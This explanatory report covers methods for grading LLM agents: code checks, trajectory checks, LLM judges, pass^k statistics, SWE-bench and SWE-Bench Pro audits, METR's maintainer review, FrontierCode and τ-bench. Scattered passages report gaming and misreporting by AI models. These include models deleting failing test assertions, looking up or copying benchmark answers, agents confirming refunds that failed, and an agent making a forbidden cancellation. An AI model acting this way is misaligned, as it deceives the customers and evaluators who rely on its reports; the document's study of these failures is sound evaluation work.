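# Choosing evaluation methods for LLM agents: judges, trajectory checks and unit tests

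## What can be graded in an agent's work, and for what purpose

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that takes in text and produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An agent is an LLM that pursues a task over several steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a web search, a database query or a command line, and it reads the result before choosing the next step. The harness is the code around the model that provides its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Agents now write software, operate websites, answer customers and gather research, and the people who build or buy them need to find out how well they do these tasks.

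When a chatbot answers an exam question, an evaluator has only the answer to grade, but an agent leaves a reply, a record of its steps and a changed environment, which can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer support. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent has tools to check the customer's identity, look up the order, issue a refund and send a confirmation. Shop policy lets it refund up to $100 without human approval, but only after the identity check.

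A task is one test case with a success criterion, here a $40 refund on the right order within the shop's rules. A trial is one attempt at the task. The trajectory, also called a trace or transcript, is the full record of the trial: reasoning, tool calls, results and final reply. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may say at the end that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

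In the shop, the agent's trajectory can contain the sentence "refund issued" when the payments table has no row for the refund. If the payment service returned an error and the agent ignored it, the customer is told about a refund they won't receive. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes similar runs, in which the agent verifies the customer's identity, explains what it will do and ends with a well-written confirmation, although the booking failed.

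### Graders and what they see

A grader is any procedure that turns a trial into a verdict or score. It can be code, a model or a person. Code graders inspect either the result or the steps.

Code that inspects the result is the easiest grader to trust. In the kettle example, a final-state check queries the payments table and confirms that it shows exactly one refund, of $40, for this order. When the agent writes software, the equivalent is a unit test, which is code that runs the software and passes or fails it. These graders are fast and cheap to run, and they always grade the same result the same way.

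They typically err by rejecting a correct result in a form nobody foresaw. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. The harness accounts for some of that gain, but the case shows how much a grader can affect a score.

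Result checks also don't assess how the agent reached the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes this point about computer-use benchmarks, where the grade depends only on the final state. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites two studies in which state checks gave credit to customer-service runs that broke the required procedure or returned nothing.

A trajectory check is code that examines which tools the agent called, with which arguments, in what order, and under which rules. It can confirm that the identity check came before the refund, which the payments table does not record. The table below shows the results of three simple graders on four possible trials of the kettle task. Its trajectory check compares tool names, arguments and order with one expected sequence. The reply-only judge is a language model that receives only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, which is a courteous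 confirmation in all four trials.

| What happened in the trial | Correct verdict | Final-state check | Trajectory check | Reply-only judge (likely verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks identity, looks up order, refunds $40, confirms | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Makes the same calls, but the refund call returns an error | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Refunds $40 without checking identity | fail | pass | fail | pass |
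| Looks up order first, then checks identity, refunds $40, confirms | pass | pass | fail | pass |

Better code would fix the trajectory check. It could require only that the identity check come before the refund, and read the result of the refund call as well as the call itself. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends separate tests for the tool name, the arguments, the result and the resulting state. These tests catch only faults that someone anticipated.

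Using a judge, a language model asked to grade a trial, requires less foresight. *AJ-Bench* (2026) prints a typical judge prompt, which gives the model the instruction and the trajectory, tells it to be impartial and look for errors and inconsistencies, and asks for an analysis followed by a verdict of true or false. A judge that receives every step like this is a step judge. Many judges also use a rubric, a written list of criteria to apply one by one. Anthropic's refund example includes criteria that would be awkward to check with code: the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had retrieved.

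A judge is flexible, but it costs money in tokens on every trial, runs more slowly than code and may grade the same trial differently the second time. *Evaluation*, the documentation of Mozilla.ai's any-agent library, also describes judges that can use tools to inspect the evidence, and rates them the most flexible option but also the slowest and most expensive.

Judges make different kinds of errors from code. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics* lists a preference for verbose, fluent and confident text, and for the judge's own generations. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds three errors specific to agents: favouring longer trajectories regardless of whether the extra steps add value, overlooking calls to nonexistent tools, and overlooking wrong arguments. A step judge may therefore get the four kettle trials wrong even though it has the evidence to grade them all correctly.

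Evaluators calibrate judges against human grades, but human grading is slow and expensive, particularly when a trajectory runs to hundreds of steps. RAND, the policy research organisation, describes evaluating open-ended tasks as a choice between naive automatic metrics and costly human grading, and it tested five designs for model graders as an alternative.

The usual compromise is to have people grade a sample and measure how well the judge agrees with them. In *ClawTrack* (2026), experts scored 50 agent turns on four dimensions, using the same rubrics as the judge. Cohen's kappa across the 200 pairs of scores was 0.851, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but 50 turns can include only a few examples of any rare failure. hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 human-labelled examples for each type of failure the judge should detect. Human labels are noisy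 too, and Anthropic's test of a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it.

### Two meanings of "unit test"

Developers use "unit test" in two senses. In the evaluation of coding agents, it means the usual software test: code that runs the program the agent wrote. LangChain's *Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025), by a company that makes tools for building agents, uses the term for a test of a single decision by the agent. The tester supplies a conversation up to a chosen point, lets the model propose its next action, and stops the run before the tool executes. In the shop example, the conversation might end just after the customer has named the order, and the test would pass if the next call is the identity check. This report uses "single-step test" for the second sense and "unit test" only for tests of software.

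About half of LangChain's test cases for four agents were single-step tests, which check one decision in a prepared situation. They need few resources and show which decision went wrong. But an agent can pass them all and still fail a full task, because in a real run each decision depends on the results of the agent's earlier steps. The tests also break when developers rename or redesign tools. *How We Benchmark Deep Agents* (Hollon and Chase, 2026) reports that LangChain moved towards end-to-end tasks as its agents' work grew longer, and kept the small deterministic tests as a fast supplement.

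### How often a grader is wrong

A grader can miss a faulty trial or flag a correct one as faulty (a false alarm). Recall is the share of faulty trials that the grader flags, and precision is the share of flagged trials that are faulty.

hamel.dev gives an example in which people find 10 failures and 100 good outputs. The grader catches 8 of the failures, a recall of 80%, and flags 5 of the good outputs, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of its 13 flags, 8 are right, so precision is 62%. Now let the agent improve until there are 1,000 good outputs for every 10 failures. The same grader raises 50 false alarms for its 8 catches, and precision drops to 14% although the grader has not changed. Overall agreement with human labels can hide the problem altogether. In the original example, a grader that passes everything agrees with people on 100 of 110 outputs, or 91%, and catches no failure at all.

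Whether a false pass or a false alarm matters more depends on how the grade will be used. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics* argues that a false pass is worse because it certifies a broken agent, while a false alarm only leads to a retry or a discarded sample. That is reasonable when deciding whether to release an agent, but too lenient on false alarms when comparing models, where errors such as those on CORE-Bench count against a model that solved the task.

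### How much of a score is chance

An agent's behavior varies between trials. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues, and recorded 60,000 trajectories. In one pair of trials, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (word fragments) and then diverged by a phrase. One trial searched a single file and ended in a patch that broke the program, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the issue. Both ran at a sampling temperature of 0, which in theory removes the randomness.

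Let p be the agent's chance of success in one trial of a given task, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance that all k trials fail is (1 − p)^k. Two common measures follow, one for at least one success in k trials and one for success in all k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If the refund agent succeeds 75% of the time, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can generate three patches and keep one that works, but a shop where three customers each expect a refund needs pass^k.

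The formulas for pass@k and pass^k apply to one task at a time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) warns against using a benchmark's average success rate in them. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks per trial on average. Putting 0.344 into the formulas with k = 5 gives a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

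The correct procedure is to compute pass^k or pass@k for each task and then average across tasks. If a task has c successes in N trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of groups of k trials that contain only successes. This equals C(c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 3, seven successes in ten trials give 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the success rate of 0.7 gives 34%, but that method is biased upwards. For pass@k, the estimate is the share of groups with at least one success.

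A pass rate measured on a limited number of tasks is uncertain as well. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent trials with pass rate p. For p = 0.75 and n = 50, this is 0.061, or about 6 percentage points. A 95% interval spans roughly two standard errors each way, from 63% to 87%, so 50 tasks cannot distinguish an agent that succeeds 75% of the time from one that succeeds 80%.

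Repeating the same tasks helps less than the formula predicts. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, treating all 400 trials as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while accounting for the grouping of trials by task gave 0.073. Extra trials measure performance on those 20 tasks more precisely, but they add no information about other tasks.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores for the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even on a fixed set of 500 tasks. They calculate that detecting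 a real 2-point gain takes about nine runs per agent, and that detecting a 1-point gain takes 36.

### Four purposes

Ranking new models requires grading them all the same way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. The harness matters too, because scores reflect the models when all of them run in one fixed harness, but reflect whole systems when the harnesses differ (*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, ICLR Blogposts).

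A grader used to rank agents must also accept solutions that its designer did not foresee. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on one benchmark after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The grader must also resist gaming. In its guide, the International Network warns of models that look up benchmark answers online or delete failing test assertions. Cost limits how many runs anyone can repeat. One public comparison of nine models took 21,730 agent runs and about $40,000, or nearly $2 a run.

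An evaluator needs to see an agent's steps to check multi-step criteria. Rules such as "never refund before the identity check" and "confirm only after the payment succeeds" are about order, which can't be verified by a final-state check or a judge that sees only the reply. Evaluators disagree about how much to grade the steps when the result is right. The shop's policy is itself a rule about steps, so a correct payment to an unverified customer is still a failure.

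To debug an agent, a developer needs to know where it fails more than how often. A pass rate of 75% means that a quarter of refunds go wrong, but it doesn't show which step caused the failures. hamel.dev advises reading the trajectory for the first upstream failure, because one early error can cause several later ones. It also suggests a table that counts failures by the last step that worked and the first that failed. In its example of an agent that queries databases, 12 failures occurred between writing a query and executing it, and 2 between choosing a tool and planning a calendar action. Once the developer has found the faulty step, a single-step test can reproduce the failure without a full run. Tuning the agent on the same tasks risks overfitting, where the agent improves on this development set but not on other tasks, such as a held-out set kept unseen until the changes are finished.

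Guarding against regressions means checking after every change that the agent still does what it did before. Anthropic distinguishes the regression suites used for this, which should pass at nearly 100%, from capability suites, which measure what an agent can do and should start with a low pass rate so that there is room to improve. Tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite once the agent has mastered them.

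A regression suite needs cheap, repeatable graders and tasks that the agent passes almost every time. If an agent succeeds on each of 50 tasks 95% of the time, all 50 pass in only about 8% of runs, and developers will spend most of their time investigating chance failures. hamel.dev therefore favours code checks for tests that run on every change. Once everything passes, it suggests running an expensive judge rarely or retiring it, unless the failure it guards against is serious.

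For all these purposes, Anthropic generally recommends using code graders where possible, judges where necessary or where their flexibility is worth the cost, and human graders sparingly, to validate and calibrate the other two. It also finds that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls is too brittle, and that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading its path. This advice is based on Anthropic's work with its own agents and its customers' agents, not on measured error rates for each type of grader.

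## SWE-bench: unit tests as a measure of new coding models

SWE-bench is a 2023 benchmark that grades coding agents with unit tests. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that usually includes new tests. The project's maintainers review the pull request, often ask for revisions, and merge it once they are satisfied. Each SWE-bench task is an issue that a merged pull request resolved.

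The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader applies the agent's edits as a patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes on the developer's fixed version, so it should also pass on any other correct fix. The second set passes on both versions, so a failure means the patch broke something that used to work. The agent doesn't see any of these tests, and a patch that fails any of them gets no credit.

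This design worked well for ranking models. A patch gets the same result whichever model wrote it. The tests run the program instead of comparing the agent's patch with the developer's, so a very different patch can still pass. The projects' developers had already written the tests for their own purposes, so grading took little extra work and no AI company was involved in it. SWE-bench's full leaderboard lists whole systems, including their harnesses, while a separate "Bash Only" list compares the language models directly.

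### How the Verified set was made

The first version of SWE-bench understated what models could do. Some tests required details that the issue did not mention. Some issues could reasonably be read in several ways, but the tests covered only one. Other tests failed because of the operating system or the Python version, regardless of what the agent had done.

In 2024 OpenAI had software developers (93, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*) review 1,699 of the problems, with three working independently on each. They judged whether the issue was clear, whether the tests were fair, and whether the task could be solved with the information given. OpenAI removed more than two thirds of the problems. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the remaining 500 as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software issues.

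AI companies soon made the Verified score a standard figure in their model announcements. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, uses the 484 problems it could validate on its own machines. In an early review, it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the Verified problems were still flawed, because maintainers had merged every underlying fix and three people had checked every problem.

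### Tests that reject correct patches

By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

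The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that made the problems extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working patches. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

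One of the tasks with overly strict tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. In the issue, a user reports that this tool ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. If the code marks `a` as a string, the user would like the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name, even though the name doesn't appear in the issue.

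Suppose an agent makes the diagram show exactly what the user asked for, but names its function `read_type_hint`. When the grader loads the test file, Python tries to import `get_annotation` and stops with an import error. None of the tests in that file run, so the grader records a failure without testing the diagram. To pass, an agent must guess the name `get_annotation` or already know it.

A task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has tests for behavior that its description doesn't mention. The function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function omits the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The developer's pull request fixed this bug together with two other issues, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two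 issues.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems. Broken tests make good models fail repeatedly, so a sample of repeated failures will contain far more broken tests than a random sample would. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16.4% of the full 500, which is already above Epoch AI's estimate. An agent that solved every other problem would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

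OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. The tests for these problems are unlikely to be too strict, since o3's patches kept passing them. They could still be too weak and accept patches that don't fix the issue, but an audit of failures can't detect that.

### Answers that the models had already seen

Some models solved the broken problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, had judged almost impossible. One of them comes from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning includes the point that Django may have added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, which the model had apparently learned from Django's release notes.

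A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data contains the test problems or their solutions. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its 12 projects are public and many companies train their models on open-source code. To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the solution and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model, adapting its approach to the answers. One judge rated how much new information about the task each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases.

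All three models reproduced the developer's patch or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reproduced a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, including the file, the method and the programmer's comment, word for word. This shows that each model was trained on some of the problems, but not how many points that added to its score.

Contamination distorts a ranking most when the tests are too strict. On the pylint task, a model that writes a good fix but wasn't trained on the original one will probably fail, while a weaker model that reproduces `get_annotation` from its training data can pass. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases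 of contamination.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, has longer and more realistic tasks and draws on private as well as public code. It is graded the same way, so an agent's patch must pass new tests for a feature without breaking what already worked. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July 2026.

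An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents examined each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests and see why attempts had failed. A researcher then made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before consulting the filter's analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither count includes broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

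Many of the faults had also appeared in the Verified set, such as tests that enforce unstated details and tests for requirements that no one could reasonably infer. Some task descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space when the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. Weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI agents' review.

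A pass rate of 80.3% means agents passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests can explain some of these, and agents may have guessed or remembered unstated details in others.

In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied the correct fix from a project's commit history, the record of changes to its code. After the firm replaced it with a benchmark called DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which stood at 73. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

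OpenAI attributes the faults in both benchmarks to where the tasks came from. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change that they already know, and they often settle its details in a long discussion with the maintainers. An agent that receives only the issue lacks that context. This time OpenAI did not name a replacement, but asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would build specifically to test models.

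### Patches that pass but would not be merged

In March 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a study of the opposite error, in which patches pass the tests but aren't good enough to use. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the Verified issues. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would with any pull request, without being told who had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

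Reviewers' decisions vary, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treated this as the highest rate an agent could be expected to reach and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Any patch that failed the tests counted as rejected.

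The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, and METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty. If the true baseline were 54%, at the lower end of the 95% interval, the gap would still be about 16 points, so sampling error in the baseline is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

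The maintainers rejected many patches for code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. The hidden tests were never meant to measure style. But the maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or did not fix the issue, faults the tests should have caught. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its patches that passed but did not work. They accepted hardly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although many of the rejected Opus patches fell short only on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

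METR does not conclude that agents cannot write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. All the agent patches came from one harness, and as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out, the study did not cover newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

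It's less clear whether the gap is growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

### Two estimates of wrongful rejection

METR's calculation assumes that the tests never reject a patch that a maintainer would merge. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues (3.7%). This looks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the problems it audited were faulty.

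Much of the difference comes from how the samples were chosen. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, where broken tests are most likely. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check across three projects, and METR did not select them at random or for difficulty. In a sample like METR's, some patches will fail fair tests because the patches are wrong.

The two organisations also counted different things, since OpenAI's engineers judged whether a problem was fair and METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch should be merged. Suppose an agent's patch for the pylint task draws the right diagram but is badly written and doesn't use the function name the tests expect. OpenAI would count the task as broken because its tests reject working patches, while METR would count the rejection as correct because a maintainer would also have rejected the patch.

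Finally, 27 issues are too few for a precise estimate. One wrongful rejection in 27 is a rate of 3.7%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%. METR's results barely changed when it corrected for the 3.7% rate, but a much higher rate would raise the number of mergeable patches and narrow the 24-point gap.

Both organisations can therefore be right. A Verified score understates how often an agent can write a working fix when the task is fair, but overstates how often a maintainer would accept its work. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, particularly when one model has been exposed to more of the answers than another.

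### FrontierCode: grading whether a maintainer would merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are short, and the agent has to work out much of what the maintainer wants from the existing code.

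Hidden tests still check whether the patch works, and commands check that the project builds and meets its formatting rules. For some complex tasks, the grader first uses a language model to adapt the tests to the agent's choices, so that a good patch isn't rejected for using a different name. On the pylint task, this step could replace `get_annotation` with the name of the agent's function.

Other checks cover what SWE-bench leaves out. The grader runs the tests the agent wrote on the original, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. It also checks that the patch changes only permitted files and no more than a set number of lines. A judge then grades the patch's quality against written criteria.

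The developers mark each criterion as either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would not merge a patch that fails it, or a less serious quality issue. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Cognition averages each model's score over five runs.

One task is to write a function `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. This code produces the same output as the maintainer's version, so it would pass a unit test of the output. FrontierCode fails it on a blocker, because if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the first line will be separated from the rest.

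This is a reasonable objection to the code, but the task did not state the requirement. Testing for an unstated requirement is fair if a competent developer would infer it. OpenAI classed such tests as faults when the requirement could not reasonably be inferred, while Cognition wants to test whether agents can infer a maintainer's preferences. Experts will disagree about which requirements a developer should infer, as they did when METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

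Before accepting a task, Cognition checks whether its tests accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. The task writer acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and looks for a wrong solution that passes, then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference and confirms that it also passes. Any team that writes tests for its own agent can copy this procedure. Lu and colleagues report that the false-positive rate (how often the grader accepts a wrong solution) is 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, but this figure comes from Cognition's own analysis. The company keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes it hard for outsiders to audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro.

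Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent that learns of a bug in one part of the code also fixes the same bug in a similar part. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because reviewers found cases that the original had overlooked. In one project, an automated audit found a security hole in the merged code. A maintainer's approval is therefore a weaker guarantee of a sound task than Epoch AI assumed in its early review of SWE-bench Verified.

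| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

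The scores of the eight models in the table span 28 points on version 2.0, compared with 11 on version 1.1. The models' order also changes, with SWE-2 falling from third place to sixth.

A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on quality, so these scores are not percentages of tasks solved. They may also depend on the harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists several harnesses in the results for that version, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

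### What a test-based score can still support

METR accepts that benchmarks can help to compare models, but in its data the ranking partly depended on who or what graded the work. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon was 4 minutes when graded by the tests and 2 when graded by the maintainers. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 50 to 8. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first either way, but GPT-5 dropped from second of the five models to a tie with the oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR warns that the estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so the exact minutes deserve little weight.

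A large difference in test scores is therefore good evidence that one model writes working code more often than another, if both ran in the same harness and neither had access to the answers. A small difference near the top of an old benchmark is not good evidence of this. When the best agents scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, they failed about 96 of its 500 problems, and OpenAI had found faults in 82 of the 500. Two models a few points apart at that level could differ mainly in how many function names they had guessed or remembered.

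When a single patch fails a test, that is a reason to check the test as well as the code. A pass means that the program behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover, which is necessary for most uses but doesn't show that the patch is ready to merge. FrontierCode uses unit tests as one of several conditions a patch must meet before its quality counts.

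## τ-bench: grading customer-service agents by the final database state

τ-bench grades customer-service agents by the entries they leave in a database, such as a cancelled booking, a new address or a refund. These agents don't write programs that a unit test could run, but much of their work is recorded in the database. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

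Each trial is a conversation between two language models. One plays the customer, following an instruction the agent never sees. The other is the agent, which receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The agent has to work out what the customer wants, look up the records, and either make the change or refuse it.

The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal or the agent hands the case to a human. The grader then resets the database to its starting state, carries out the actions an annotator listed as the right answer, and compares the result with the agent's final database. For some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required text. The agent passes only if the databases match and any required text is present.

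Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and the policy allows it. One agent looks up the customer's profile first, another starts with the reservation, and a third asks two extra questions. Questions and look-ups don't change the database, so all three agents pass if they cancel the right flight. A trajectory check that required one exact sequence of actions would fail at least two of them.

The comparison needs no judge because both databases consist of exact values that ordinary code can compare. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench partly because this verdict is deterministic. If an agent passes one trial of a task and fails the next, the cause is the agent or the simulated customer, not inconsistent grading.

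A judge can also be worse at noticing unwanted changes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 trials run on τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. In one trial, the policy required the agent to refuse a cancellation, but the agent cancelled the reservation and ended the conversation politely. The database comparison failed this trial, while a judge that read the transcript passed it. Of 11 trials in which human annotators confirmed a forbidden change, the judge passed at least 10. A few lines of code caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred.

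### Consistency, then and now

In the first tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks per trial. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was only about 25% in retail. Many of its retail successes were therefore on tasks it would sometimes fail if another customer made the same request.

Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 79% of retail tasks per trial and had a pass^4 of 58%.

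τ²-bench, which Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, introduced, added telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too, so the agent must guide the customer through some of the steps. These tasks no longer separate the best models. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects scores that developers report, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* marks the whole benchmark as saturated.

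Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, is harder. Its new banking tasks require the agent to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and the grader still checks the resulting database. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, solved about 25% of these tasks. When it was given exactly the documents it needed, it solved 40%.

### Passing by doing nothing

In many airline tasks, the agent should leave the database unchanged. For example, when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and decline. If the task has no required text, the grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that ends the conversation without reading the request also passes.

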